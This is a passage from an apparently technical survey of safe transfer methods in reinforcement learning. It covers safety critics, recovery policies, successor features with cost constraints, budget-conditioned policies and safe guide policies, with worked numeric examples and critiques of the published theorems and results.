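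Fine-tuning on the target task starts from the pre-trained policy. The policy update maximises the new reward plus SAC's bonus for randomness and a term ν(ε − Q_safe(s, a)), where ν is a Lagrange multiplier. This term trains the policy to propose actions that pass the filter. The filter stays on from the first step, so safety doesn't depend on ν having reached the right value. The fine-tuning algorithm does not update the critic.

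### Results on three simulated tasks

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent with noisy movements can reach its goal over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer, safer detour. In the second, Minitaur, a four-legged robot, learns to walk at 0.3 m/s in the source task and must reach 0.4 m/s in the target task without falling. In a variant, the target speed stays the same but the friction under its feet rises by 25%. In the third, a five-fingered hand learns to give a cube a quarter turn and must then turn it 50% farther without dropping it.

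They compared SQRL with plain SAC, which had the same pre-training and fine-tuning but no safety critic, and with four methods designed to limit risk, including CPO. On the bridge task every method learned to earn a high reward, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with a fall rate of 1%. Minitaur fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with SAC. SQRL also learned the faster gait more quickly and steadily, because SAC's reward dropped sharply whenever it explored a policy that fell over.

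In the cube task, SQRL had the fewest drops, but SAC earned more reward. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute SQRL's lower reward to an overly cautious safety policy. The target task required larger rotations than the critic had seen in pre-training, so the critic had to extrapolate further from its data than in the other tasks.

The threshold gives the designer some control over this trade-off. On the bridge task, an agent with ε = 0.05 took the detour and one with ε = 0.2 crossed between the pits. But the designer has to choose ε and γ_safe in the source task, because trying values in the target would cause the failures the method is meant to prevent.

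### A second policy for emergencies

SQRL trains a single policy to earn reward and keep its predicted risk low. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) divides these jobs between two policies. The task policy maximises reward without regard to safety. When the safety critic rates its proposed action as too risky, a recovery policy trained only to reduce predicted risk acts instead. In sim-to-real transfer, a pessimistic cost forecast can trigger a similar switch.

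Suppose the task policy proposes to drive forward, and the recovery policy takes over and brakes. If the agent stores "brake" with the resulting reward, the task policy learns nothing about its own proposal and may keep making it. Thananjeyan and colleagues store the proposed action instead of the executed one, so the task policy learns that proposing to drive forward in that state leads to standing still. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task.

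Recovery RL trains both its critic and its recovery policy on recorded constraint violations before the task begins. To collect these recordings in the navigation tasks, the researchers steered the agent into the nearest obstacle from many starting points. The recordings can come from other tasks, but in the experiments they came from the environment where the agent later learned. The experiments therefore show the value of experience with failure more than the effect of changing tasks.

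Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations over all of training in six simulated tasks. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. The comparison included SQRL, and every method with a safety critic started with the same recorded violations, so the difference lies in how the methods used the critic. On a physical surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, Recovery RL's ratio was three times that of the next best method. The other methods in that test were an unconstrained agent and a Lagrangian method, with three runs each.

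Pre-training accounted for much of the benefit. In one task, a robot arm had to pull a block out from among others without toppling any. Performance fell sharply without pre-training, but only slightly when the critic and recovery policy were no longer updated during the task. A thousand recorded steps were enough for good results.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. So the critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation, perhaps because the warning came too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because a human supervisor could intervene at that point. Intervening would help only if the situation were still recoverable and the supervisor acted fast enough.

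### Priors from several earlier tasks

Both methods need someone to label failures. *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues, 2019) instead infers danger from the rewards of earlier tasks, in which the agent learned to reach several goals in the same environment. Whether moving left is right depends on the goal, but walking into a wall is bad for all of them.

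For each earlier task i, they calculate how much worse an action is than the best one available:

wᵢ(s, a) = | ( Qᵢ(s, a) − max Qᵢ(s, ·) ) / max Qᵢ(s, ·) |

They multiply the average of these values by a measure of how evenly they are spread over the tasks, and mark the action as undesirable if the result exceeds a threshold. With four earlier tasks and a threshold of 0.35, an action with w = 0.8 in every task scores 0.8 and is marked as undesirable, while an action with w = 0.8 in one task and 0 in the other three scores 0.19 and is not.

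The agent then estimates the reward behind each undesirable action from the old value functions and learns a new value function, the prior, from these estimates alone. While exploring a new task, it has a probability ρ of 0.95 of replacing any action that scores below average under the prior. The method needs no separate cost function, but it can find only dangers that the earlier rewards penalised, such as collisions, which each gave a reward of −1 in the main experiment.

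Karimpanal and colleagues also calculate how good a prior must be. If U of the n actions in a state are unsafe and the prior has correctness C, meaning the probability that it does not pass an unsafe action as safe, the rate of unsafe exploration changes by a factor of

1 − ρ (nC − U) / (n − U)

With four actions, one of them unsafe, and C = 0.9, the factor is 0.18, so the prior prevents more than four in five unsafe exploratory actions. At C = 0.25 the factor is 1 and the prior doesn't help, and below 0.25 it does harm. The formula therefore gives the point at which negative transfer begins, which is rare.

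In a grid world with four earlier goals, the prior reduced collisions and improved the reward from the start. It also helped in Safety Gym, although PPO-Lagrangian, which could observe the costs directly, was much safer there but earned less reward. The prior was less reliable when the map changed. After the researchers added or removed some obstacles, the old prior was a better starting point for learning a new one than no prior. After they moved most obstacles two cells up and to the right, it was slightly worse than no prior. In these tests, the researchers measured the error in learning the new prior, not the number of collisions. However, an agent that relied on the old prior would have avoided walls that were no longer there.

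### Risk in unfamiliar situations

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy during fine-tuning has a discounted failure probability of at most ε. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, that the pre-training data cover every state and action the agent meets in the target task, and that the agent can get from every safe state to another safe state. It also assumes that any action that can cause a failure does so with probability above ε. They make these assumptions for the analysis but not in their experiments.

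Without the condition on failure probabilities, the guarantee can fail even when the critic is exact. Suppose a robot can cross a slippery patch, with an 8% chance of falling, or walk around it. In the source task, it crosses at most one patch and is careful afterwards. Ignoring discounting, the critic correctly predicts a risk of 0.08 for crossing, which is below the threshold of 0.1. The target task has ten patches on the direct route and rewards speed, so the new policy crosses them all. Each crossing passes the filter because the predicted risk is still 0.08, which is correct only if the robot takes no further risks. The probability of at least one fall is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%.

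A change in dynamics also invalidates the critic's predictions, even in states that the pre-training data covers well. If a step has a 5% chance of causing a fall in the source and 15% in the target, the critic still predicts 5% and the filter allows the step. In states far from the pre-training data, the predicted risk may be too high or too low. When the agent finds no acceptable action in such a state, it takes the action with the lowest predicted risk, which may be the one whose risk the critic underestimates most.

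Online learning tends to correct a cost critic's underestimates, though each correction requires a violation, but it tends not to correct overestimates. This is the case in Recovery RL, which keeps updating its critic during the task. SQRL keeps its critic fixed, so underestimates persist too, and only the reward lost when the episode ends discourages the agent from repeating a failure. Overestimates matter more with a filter than with a penalty, because a filter blocks the action outright and may prevent the agent from learning the new task.

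### Making the critic pessimistic

One response is to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2021) train a critic to give conservative estimates of safety, and prove an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure at every training iteration. They also analyze the trade-off between safety and policy improvement.

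In transfer, the size of this drawback depends on how much the target task differs from the source. A critic that rates all unfamiliar states as dangerous works well if the agent can do the new task in familiar states, but if the task requires new states, as the larger cube rotations did, it blocks the actions the agent has to learn.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) applies a similar idea when nobody can observe the costs. Its algorithm, SafeQIL, starts from demonstrations of an expert completing a task safely. A second network, a discriminator, estimates how likely a state is to belong to the demonstrations. In states that probably do not, the agent receives a penalty instead of the task reward, and the algorithm lowers the value of the agent's actions towards that of the nearest demonstrated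 state. This gives the agent a reason to return to familiar states. Because the demonstrations show the same task the agent has to learn, SafeQIL is a method for inferring safety, not a test of transfer.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) measures what happens to a pessimistic critic when the environment changes. The critic consists of five networks, each of which predicts the probability that a simulated four-legged robot will stay on its feet for a fixed number of further steps. The agent uses the average of the lowest 40% of these predictions. For example, if the networks predict 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40, the agent uses 0.50, the average of the two lowest, rather than the overall average of 0.76. When the value is too low, a safety layer changes the policy's action by the smallest amount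 that it calculates to be sufficient.

Ju and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground and then tested it under external pushes on flat and uneven ground. Despite its pessimism, the critic wrongly rated 17.6% of unsafe episodes as safe on uneven ground, compared with 8.0% on flat ground. Its warnings came an average of 25 steps before a failure on uneven ground and 30 on flat ground. An existing fall predictor without an ensemble missed 24.8% of unsafe episodes on uneven ground and 16.8% on flat ground, and it gave shorter warnings.

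These error rates are hard to reconcile with the overall accuracy in the same table, which is only 62% on flat ground and 58% on uneven ground. The change from flat to uneven ground is therefore more informative than the values themselves. The robot with the safety layer still completed more episodes than one without it or one with a critic that looks only one step ahead.

A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic became too cautious on unfamiliar ground, which reduced the reward and sometimes the success rate. The experiment took place entirely in simulation. It tested the critic under changed dynamics, with a policy trained alongside it, but not whether the critic can protect an agent that is learning a new task.

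### Collecting failures in the target task

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, reduce the mismatch by recording the kinds of failure the agent is likely to cause. Their method, FARL, improves a robot policy that has already learned from demonstrations. To train the failure predictor in simulation, they add noise to this policy and record the resulting failures. On a physical robot, a person steers the arm into likely failures by remote control. People also demonstrate how to escape dangerous situations, and a recovery policy learns from these examples. All the demonstrations for each physical task took 30 to 60 minutes in total.

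FARL replaces the safety critic with a learned dynamics model. Before each action, the model simulates the next few steps under the task policy and adds up the predicted failures. If the total is too high, the recovery policy acts. Both the model and the recovery policy stay fixed while the task policy learns, because Li and colleagues consider the failure data too scarce to train the recovery policy further.

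In four simulated tasks in which a robot arm pushes or kicks objects, FARL had failures in 43.6% fewer episodes than the same learning algorithm without protection. Replacing the dynamics model with a safety critic like the one in Recovery RL increased failures in every task. The increase was largest (92%) in the task with a rolling ball and smallest in the task of pushing an object past a vase, where it was well within the variation between runs.

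Li and colleagues also tested copied weights in simulation by fine-tuning the same pre-trained policy with PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and CPO. On the simplest pushing task, the returns were 421, 95 and 156, compared with 4,594 for FARL. They suspect that the constrained objectives move the policy too far from what it had learned.

On a physical Franka arm, they ran three tasks for 50 episodes each and report 73.1% fewer failures than without protection. This figure is based on individual steps in a failure state, so it isn't directly comparable with the 43.6% reduction in simulation, which is based on episodes. They also report an 11.3% improvement in performance, which matches FARL's average gain over its own policy before fine-tuning. By the same calculation, the unprotected algorithm gained 15.0%, from a lower starting point in each task. FARL's final return was higher in two of the three tasks,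 but the differences were small relative to the variation in the results. The evidence that FARL reduces failures is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves performance.

FARL shows that a fixed predictor can protect a physical robot while it learns, provided the predictor was trained on failures from the same task. Li and colleagues did not test whether the predictor still works when the task changes, but they suggest training on failures from many tasks and robots as future work.

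## Recombining policies from earlier tasks with successor features

A failure predictor can block dangerous actions, but the agent still has to learn the new task. An agent that has learned several tasks may have policies that suit parts of the new one. To reuse them safely, it needs to estimate the total reward and cost of each old policy in the new task. An ordinary critic predicts totals for a single reward or cost function, so it can't provide these estimates. Successor features are totals of simpler quantities, from which the agent can calculate a policy's total reward and cost in many tasks.

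### Successor features

A feature is a number that describes one step, such as the distance covered or whether the robot touched a hazard. Let φ(s, a, s′) be the list of features for a step from state s to state s′ with action a. The method assumes that the reward and cost of every task are weighted sums of the same features:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w_r  and  c(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w_c

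Only the weights w_r and w_c differ between tasks. The successor features of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of the features if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φₜ ]

The policy's expected reward is the inner product ψ^π(s, a) · w_r, which multiplies each total by its weight and adds the results. Its expected cost is ψ^π(s, a) · w_c. A network learns successor features like a critic, with φ + γψ^π(s′, a′) as its training target, but it predicts a list of totals instead of one. Barreto and colleagues introduced successor features in 2017 for tasks with the same dynamics but different rewards.

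For example, suppose an agent has a bold policy with feature totals of 10 for progress and 4 for hazard contact, and a careful policy with totals of 4 and 0. If the target task gives a reward of 1 per unit of progress and a cost of 1 per contact, the bold policy has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, while the careful policy has a reward of 4 and no cost, as in the fast/slow problem. If another task gives a reward of 2 per unit of progress, the rewards are 20 and 8. The agent can calculate these values without running either policy.

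An agent that doesn't know the weights can estimate them from the rewards and costs of single steps, which takes far less data than learning long-term totals. But it has to incur some costs to learn the cost weights, so it can start safely only if the designer supplies those weights or they haven't changed since the source task.

### Choosing among old policies under a constraint

Generalised policy improvement (GPI) combines the old policies into a new one. In each state, the agent calculates the value of every action under every old policy and takes the action with the highest value. It repeats the comparison in the next state, so it may follow one policy to a doorway and another from there to the goal. With exact values, the combined policy earns at least as much reward as the best old policy, because the agent switches only when another policy has a higher value.

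This guarantee covers a single total, and the policy with the highest reward may break the cost limit. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended GPI to constraints in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, which appeared at the robotics conference ICRA in 2023. Their method, SFT-CoP, scores each action by its reward minus its cost times the Lagrange multiplier λ:

π(s) = the action a with the highest value of Q_r,i(s, a) − λ Q_c,i(s, a) over all old policies i

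With λ = 1, the bold policy in the example scores 10 − 4 = 6 and the careful one scores 4, so the agent chooses the bold policy. With λ = 2, the scores are 2 and 4, so it chooses the careful one. The choice switches at λ = 1.5, where both score 4. If the target task doubles the reward for progress, the switch happens at λ = 3 instead, so the agent can't just copy the multiplier from the source task.

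### Estimating the multiplier

Learning the multiplier by trial and error in the target would cause the violations that transfer is supposed to prevent. Feng and colleagues calculate it from the old policies' values instead. Starting from λ = 0, the algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Find the old policy with the highest score at the current λ.
2. Add to λ a step size times the amount by which that policy's cost exceeds the budget, and replace a negative result by zero.

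In the example with a budget of 1 and step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, λ first jumps to 3. It then falls to 2.5, 2.17, 1.92, 1.72, 1.55 and 1.41, and rises again to 1.78. The swings shrink as the steps get smaller, and λ converges to 1.5. The agent takes no actions during this search. (The published formula for the second step contains the policy's reward where the derivation requires its constraint value, apparently a misprint.)

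Feng and colleagues prove that the procedure converges if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The proof allows random mixtures of the old policies, because a finite set of policies can have a duality gap. It also assumes that some mixture meets the constraint. If the old policies had costs of 3 and 4 and the budget were 1, no mixture could meet the constraint, and λ would grow without bound.

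The right multiplier depends on the state, so the agent re-estimates it at every step, or periodically to save computation. Each estimate uses the same budget and doesn't subtract the cost already incurred.

### What the theorem bounds

Feng and colleagues bound the difference between the best possible score in the target task and the score of the combined policy. They state the constraint as a lower limit τ on a safety utility instead of an upper limit on cost, which is equivalent. For any source task i, and therefore for the most similar one, the difference is at most

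2/(1 − γ) × [ φ_max ‖w_r − w_r,i‖ + φ_max ‖λ\* w_c − λᵢ\* w_c,i‖ + |λ\* − λ̃| + ε(1 + λ̃) ] + 2τ |λ\* − λᵢ\*|

Here λ\* and λᵢ\* are the optimal multipliers of the target and the source, λ̃ is the estimate, φ_max is the largest length of a feature vector, and ε is the largest error in the predicted values. The terms in the brackets measure, in order, the difference in rewards, the difference in constraints weighted by their multipliers, the error in the estimated multiplier, and the function approximation error. The last term grows with the difference between the two tasks' multipliers.

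The factor in front is large (40 at γ = 0.95), so an error of 0.1 in the multiplier adds 4 to the bound, and a prediction error of 0.01 with λ̃ = 1.5 adds 1. For comparison, the total discounted utility is at most 20.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem bounds the score but not the cost. In the example with a budget of 1 and λ = 1.5, the bold policy reaches the best possible score, but its cost is four times the budget. The optimal safe policy mixes the two policies at random, whereas SFT-CoP always takes the highest-scoring action. Feng and colleagues list finding stochastic policies with a similar guarantee as an open problem.

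### Experiments with fixed dangers and changing rewards

Feng and colleagues tested SFT-CoP in three simulated environments:

- In Four-Room, an agent crosses a grid with traps and collects objects on the way to a goal. It learns 128 tasks in a row, each with new random rewards for three types of object.
- In Reacher, a two-link robot arm learns to reach four targets, some of them inside unsafe regions. Eight further targets serve as tests.
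- In a version of Safety Gym, a robot can press a safe button and a button inside a trap before it reaches the goal. The buttons' rewards differ between four tasks.

The agent stores its successor features in a table in Four-Room and approximates them with a neural network in the other two environments. In all three, the dangers stay the same and only the rewards change. The theory also covers changes in the cost weights, but these experiments don't test them.

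Feng and colleagues report the results mostly as curves. SFT-CoP generally had the fewest failures, and its reward rose as it learned more tasks. An agent that used successor features without a constraint, and instead added the cost to its reward as a penalty, had more failures. CPO and a primal-dual form of Q-learning both learned from scratch and performed much worse. This is partly because each Reacher task lasted 100,000 steps, and CPO needed about 350,000 to learn a safe policy.

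Two further tests separate the effects of the multiplier and of GPI. In Four-Room, agents with the multiplier fixed at 0 or 1 failed more often than agents that estimated it, even infrequently. An agent that estimated the multiplier but only copied the successor features from the previous task, without GPI, had about as few failures as SFT-CoP, but it earned less reward and didn't improve over later tasks. In this environment, the multiplier therefore accounts for most of the safety, while recombining policies accounts for most of the gain in reward.

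SFT-CoP still had failures during training because the agent explored with random actions, which made up 12% of its steps in Four-Room. When the researchers turned exploration off after task 64, failures almost stopped.

The budgets in the main experiments were close to zero. In Four-Room, a trap contact costs 0.1 and the budget is 0.000005, so even after discounting, a single contact in the first 190 of an episode's 200 steps exceeds the budget. The best safe policy avoids the traps and does not need to randomise. The experiments therefore mostly do not test the problem in the example, where the agent should use part of its budget.

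### Penalising variance instead of limiting cost

The closest earlier method has no cost limit. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, treat risk as unpredictability of the total reward R. Their agent maximises a quantity called entropic utility, which is approximately

E[R] + (β/2) Var[R]

A negative β makes the agent avoid variance. The agent stores the covariance matrix Σ of the feature totals along with their expected values. The variance under new reward weights w is then wᵀΣw, so the agent can still evaluate an old policy in a new task without running it.

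Gimelfarb and colleagues prove that GPI keeps its guarantee for entropic utility, up to approximation errors, if the agent includes risk when it evaluates the source policies. It is not enough for the source policies themselves to be risk-averse. In a small grid with two types of trap, both types carry a penalty of 20 in one source task and none in the other. In the target task, only one type carries the penalty. An agent that included risk in its evaluation combined the two source policies into the best risk-averse route, but an agent that compared only their expected rewards did not find this route.

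In this version of Four-Room, a trap has a small chance of activating, which ends the episode with a penalty. Over 128 tasks, the risk-aware agent failed less and less often, while failures rose slightly with ordinary successor features. However, the risk-aware agent generally earned less reward. On Reacher, it also had considerably fewer failures on the test targets, although most of the dangerous areas were centred on targets it had never trained to reach. Because covariances are hard to learn with deep networks, the Reacher agent estimates a histogram for each feature and ignores correlations between features.

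Variance is a good measure of the risk of rare accidents, but it misses harm that is certain. With β = −2, the score is the mean reward minus its variance. A trap with a 5% chance of a reward of −2 therefore scores −0.1 − 0.19 = −0.29. A trap that always gives −0.1 has the same mean but no variance, so it scores −0.1. Variance also penalizes rare gains. A prize with a 5% chance of a reward of 2 scores 0.1 − 0.19 = −0.09, so the agent avoids it.

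The experiments of Feng and colleagues fit this pattern. The risk-aware agent left behind objects that gave a reward 5% of the time, while SFT-CoP collected them. In the main experiments, where traps had a fixed cost, the risk-aware agent didn't avoid the unsafe areas. When the traps activated at random, the two methods were about equally safe. SFT-CoP's safety advantage therefore depends on the type of danger. It also lets the designer set a limit on harm, whereas β, like a fixed penalty, controls harm only indirectly.

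### Changes in the cost function

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) test how their agent, SafeDSR, adapts when the dangers move. SafeDSR learns features along with the successor features of its current policy and separate weights for reward and cost. When the cost function changes, it can relearn the weights from single steps, while an ordinary cost critic has to relearn long-term total costs.

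The agent first learned to cross a simulated room with costly cells arranged in a diamond, which the researchers then changed to a large square. Retraining only the reward and cost weights quickly shifted the agent's path towards the new safe area. In a harder test, the researchers swapped the safe and costly cells, so the agent had to cross the area it had learned to avoid. It still found a route, but retraining the whole model sometimes worsened performance unless the feature network had been pre-trained on random observations from the room.

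Girstl and colleagues suspect that the agent lacked good features for the area it had avoided. Constraints make this more likely, because a safe source policy collects little data in dangerous states, and those states may be safe in a later task. Random observations solve the problem in a simulator. In a physical environment, somebody has to collect the observations without causing harm, for instance by photographing an empty warehouse.

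SafeDSR also learned well from scratch in larger mazes. With two rooms and a cost budget of 5, it reached the goal within the budget about 2,140 times during training, compared with about 100 for a similar algorithm without successor features. With one room, the other algorithm did better, reaching the goal within the budget about 8,160 times to SafeDSR's 3,790. The researchers tuned SafeDSR for this work and adapted the other algorithm to match it, so the comparison may favour SafeDSR.

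Relearning the weights works only if the new cost is a weighted sum of the existing features. If the features are progress and hazard contact, no weights can represent a cost for noise. The best fit may attribute some of the noise cost to progress, and the agent ignores the rest. Feng and colleagues' theorem assumes an exact fit, so its bound doesn't include this error. Adding features makes a poor fit less likely, but Girstl and colleagues note that suitable linear features are hard to find in high-dimensional environments.

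### Changes in the dynamics

Successor features depend on the source task's dynamics because they add up features over the states the agent will visit later. If a slippery floor raises the careful policy's hazard contact from 0 to 2, the stored total is still 0, and no penalty weight on contact can correct it. The agent would keep choosing the careful policy as if it involved no hazard contact.

*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the GPI bound to tasks with different dynamics, but without a safety constraint. One term in the bound depends on the old task that best matches the target, and another depends on the old task whose dynamics differ most. A single outdated policy can therefore mislead the agent, because GPI selects the action with the highest predicted value even when that prediction is wrong.

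The bound is also very sensitive to mismatch. With γ = 0.95, a single old task and reward weights that match the target's, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss once the dynamics term reaches 0.0025, which corresponds to moving about 0.13% of the probability from one next state to another. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for larger changes.

Nikulski and colleagues add weights for the dynamics to those for the reward. In a three-by-four grid, they varied the penalty for each step and the probability of slipping. After training on four combinations of these, their agent chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states on average across the test combinations, compared with 86.7% for an agent trained the same way without dynamics weights. Both agents received the true values of their weights, which a robot would have to estimate. Other methods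 train the safe policy itself to withstand changed dynamics.

### Changes in the budget alone

When only the budget changes, the stored reward and cost values remain correct. In the example, however, the optimal multiplier is 1.5 for every budget between 0 and 4, so recalculating it doesn't determine how often the agent should be bold.

*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces CCPO, a method that gives the budget to the policy as an input. CCPO trains the policy with a few budgets and then uses it with others without retraining. It represents each critic as an inner product of features of the state and action with weights that depend on the budget.

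To train the policy, CCPO first solves a convex optimisation problem for each budget. The solution raises the probability of actions with high Q_r − λ Q_c, keeps the expected cost within the budget and stays close to the current policy. The policy network then learns to reproduce the solutions for all sampled budgets, including budgets for which the agent has collected no data.

Yao and colleagues trained simulated robots with budgets of 20, 40 and 60 and tested them with 13 budgets from 10 to 70. In the Circle tasks, a robot earns reward for moving in a circle but must stay in a smaller safe region. In the Run tasks, it must run fast without crossing boundaries or exceeding a speed limit. The table compares CCPO with SAC-Lagrangian, which also received the budget as an input, and with a blend of three policies, each trained with TRPO-Lagrangian for one of the training budgets. Each cell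 gives the average reward, then the average cost in excess of the budget.

| Task | CCPO | SAC-Lagrangian with budget input | Blended TRPO-Lagrangian policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 711 / 0.6 | 774 / 5.3 | 699 / 4.5 |
| Car-Circle | 406 / 1.6 | 332 / 12.2 | 461 / 7.8 |
| Drone-Circle | 631 / 0.3 | 694 / 13.2 | 381 / 6.6 |
| Drone-Run | 459 / 0.2 | 356 / 8.7 | 462 / 48.0 |
| Ant-Run | 661 / 3.1 | 616 / 8.5 | 630 / 0.2 |

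CCPO had the smallest excess in four of the five tasks, but its excess was never zero, so it still broke some of the limits. Yao and colleagues prove a bound on the excess that shrinks as the number of training budgets grows. They assume that the critics have the inner-product form and that the critics' weights are nearly polynomial functions of the budget.

The factored critic contributed much of the benefit. Without it, the excess on Drone-Circle rose from 0.3 to 8.7. Doubling the number of training budgets for the blended policies reduced their average excess only from 16.7 to 12.5, while CCPO averaged 0.7 with three budgets. This comparison excludes Ant-Run, where blending worked best.

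## Guiding a new learner with a policy trained only for safety

An agent that recombines old policies needs earlier tasks whose rewards resemble the new one's. But a designer often knows the dangers of an environment before knowing the task. For example, a laboratory can teach a robot to avoid collisions before deciding where it will have to drive. Yang and colleagues therefore train a policy, called the safe guide (SaGui), in a source task that has costs but no task reward. In the target task, the guide protects and teaches a second policy, the student.

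In the source task, the guide learns to move around widely within the cost limit. In the target task, the student earns extra reward for actions that the guide would also be likely to take. While the student is learning, control of the robot switches between the guide and the student. The guide doesn't change after the source task, so one guide can serve many students with different tasks.

### Why the guide needs a reward for moving

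Without a task reward, the guide can keep the cost low most easily by standing still. Yang and colleagues first tried to prevent this by maximising the guide's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, while keeping the cost within its limit. This guide, MaxEnt, was safe but explored only a small area.

Random actions explore poorly because they tend to cancel out. A robot that moves one centimetre in a random direction at each step is typically about 32 cm from its start after 1,000 steps, while a robot that keeps going straight is ten metres away. Entropy measures the variety of actions in each state, not the variety of states that the robot reaches.

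Yang and colleagues therefore add a bonus equal to the expected distance between the current state and the next one. The designer chooses how to measure this distance, and in the experiments it is how far the robot moves in one step. The guide learns with SAC-Lagrangian, using the distance bonus as its reward and keeping the bonus for randomness.

The movement bonus doesn't reward exploration directly, since a robot driving in circles at full speed would collect all of it, but Yang and colleagues found that large steps combined with random actions worked well in practice. The later *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) addresses the problem more directly by training a guide to maximise the entropy of the states it visits, so that it spreads its time over the environment. The guide is then used to teach a student in the same way.

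### What the safety theorem covers

In Safety Gym, the student senses both the goal and nearby dangers. The source task has no goal, so the guide never learned to use goal readings. In the target task, a mapping Ξ removes these readings from each observation, and the guide chooses its action based on the remaining ones.

By the theorem of Yang and colleagues on changes of reward, a guide that is safe in the source task is also safe in the target task if the actions are the same, the target budget is no smaller and Ξ preserves expected cost. The last condition means that if Ξ maps two target states to the same source state, each action must have the same expected future cost in both. With Q for the guide's expected future cost, the proof is one line:

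Q_target(s, a) = Q_source(Ξ(s), a) ≤ d_source ≤ d_target

The first inequality holds because the guide is safe in the source task, and the second is the condition on the budgets. To prove the equality, Yang and colleagues define the source task's costs and dynamics as weighted averages over the target states that Ξ merges. They then consider an agent that spends its first T steps in the source task and the rest in the target task. Each extra step in the source task replaces a target state with an average over merged states. The merged states all have the same expected cost, so averaging over them doesn't change it. By induction, the expected cost is the same for every T, and so also for an agent that stays in the source task.

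If a delivery robot's guide ignores the destination, its risk of hitting a hazard doesn't depend on where the destination is, so the mapping can remove the goal sensor. The mapping must keep the robot's speed, however, because speed affects the guide's expected cost. If that cost at a certain distance from a hazard is 1 when the robot is slow and 5 when it is fast, a source task that merges the two states with equal weight gives an expected cost of 3. The guide would then appear to meet a budget of 4, but the fast robot would exceed it. The goal sensor can also matter for safety. For example, if people gather at the delivery point, the goal's position indicates where a collision is likely.

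The condition on the mapping, as written, applies to every policy in the target task, which is too strict even for the goal sensor. A policy that drives straight towards the goal has a higher expected cost when a hazard lies in the way, so its cost depends on the goal's position. The proof requires the condition only for policies that, like the guide, ignore the deleted readings.

The theorem therefore covers only the guide. It doesn't cover the student, which uses the goal sensor and keeps changing, or the mixture of guide and student that controls the robot during training. Even for the guide, the theorem no longer applies if the robot's mass or friction changes, a problem Zubia and colleagues address.

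### How the student learns from the guide

The student is a new network, because a policy trained to roam is hard to adapt to a specific task. It learns with SAC-Lagrangian from the modified reward

r(s, a) + λ log π_guide(a | Ξ(s))

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the second term penalises actions that the guide would rarely take. With λ = 2, the penalty is 1.4 for an action that the guide takes half the time and 9.2 for one that it takes 1% of the time. Because the multiplier rises while the student is over budget, the student imitates the guide more closely when it is unsafe. Learning to imitate another policy in this way is called policy distillation.

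The penalty is one part of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student and the guide. The other part rewards the student for acting randomly and merges with SAC's own bonus for randomness. The algorithm adjusts that bonus to maintain only a minimum level of randomness, so the student can become more deterministic than the guide.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of this work, argue that the guide's influence vanishes once the student is safe, and the student then solves the original problem. This is true if the best policy stays below the budget, because the multiplier then falls to zero, but the multiplier generally stays positive if the best policy uses the whole budget. Suppose it settles at 1.5, and the student can choose between two actions with the same cost. One has a reward of 10,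 and the guide takes it 10% of the time. The other has a reward of 9, and the guide takes it 60% of the time. After the penalties, they are worth 6.5 and 8.2, so the student favours the action with the lower reward.

The student also has to learn from steps in which the guide acted, which can make its critics diverge. To limit this problem, Yang and colleagues weight each step by

π_student(a | s) / π_acting(a | s)

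where π_acting is the policy that chose the action. They keep the weight between 0.1 and 2. If the guide took an action with probability 0.5 and the student would take it with probability 0.02, the ratio is 0.04 and the algorithm uses 0.1. Steps in which the student acted have a weight of 1. The weight corrects for the choice of action, but not for the fact that the guide also visits different states.

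### Switching between guide and student

Yang and colleagues compare two rules for deciding which policy acts. Under linear decay, the guide acts with a probability that starts at 1 and falls at a constant rate over training. In early episodes, the acting policy can change at every step, but later a single policy usually acts for the whole episode.

Under control-switch, the student starts every episode, and the guide takes over for the rest of the episode after the first step with a positive cost. The student keeps control for longer as it improves, so no schedule is necessary. The algorithm stores the two policies' steps separately and draws three quarters of its training data from the student's steps.

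Control-switch reacts to harm, whereas the safety critic in Recovery RL predicts it. Control-switch therefore can't enforce a ban on unsafe steps, but it suits a budget that allows a few. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1 and the guide's expected cost from any state is at most 5. Ignoring discounting, the student's first unsafe step adds 1, so the expected cost of an episode can reach 6. A designer with a budget of 5 could compensate by training the guide with a budget of 4.

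This calculation requires the guide to be safe from every state in which it might take over. In practice, Yang and colleagues train the guide to meet the budget on average over the states in its replay buffer. The student may hand over control when the robot is moving fast among several hazards, a situation the guide has rarely encountered because it avoids such states.

### Results in Safety Gym

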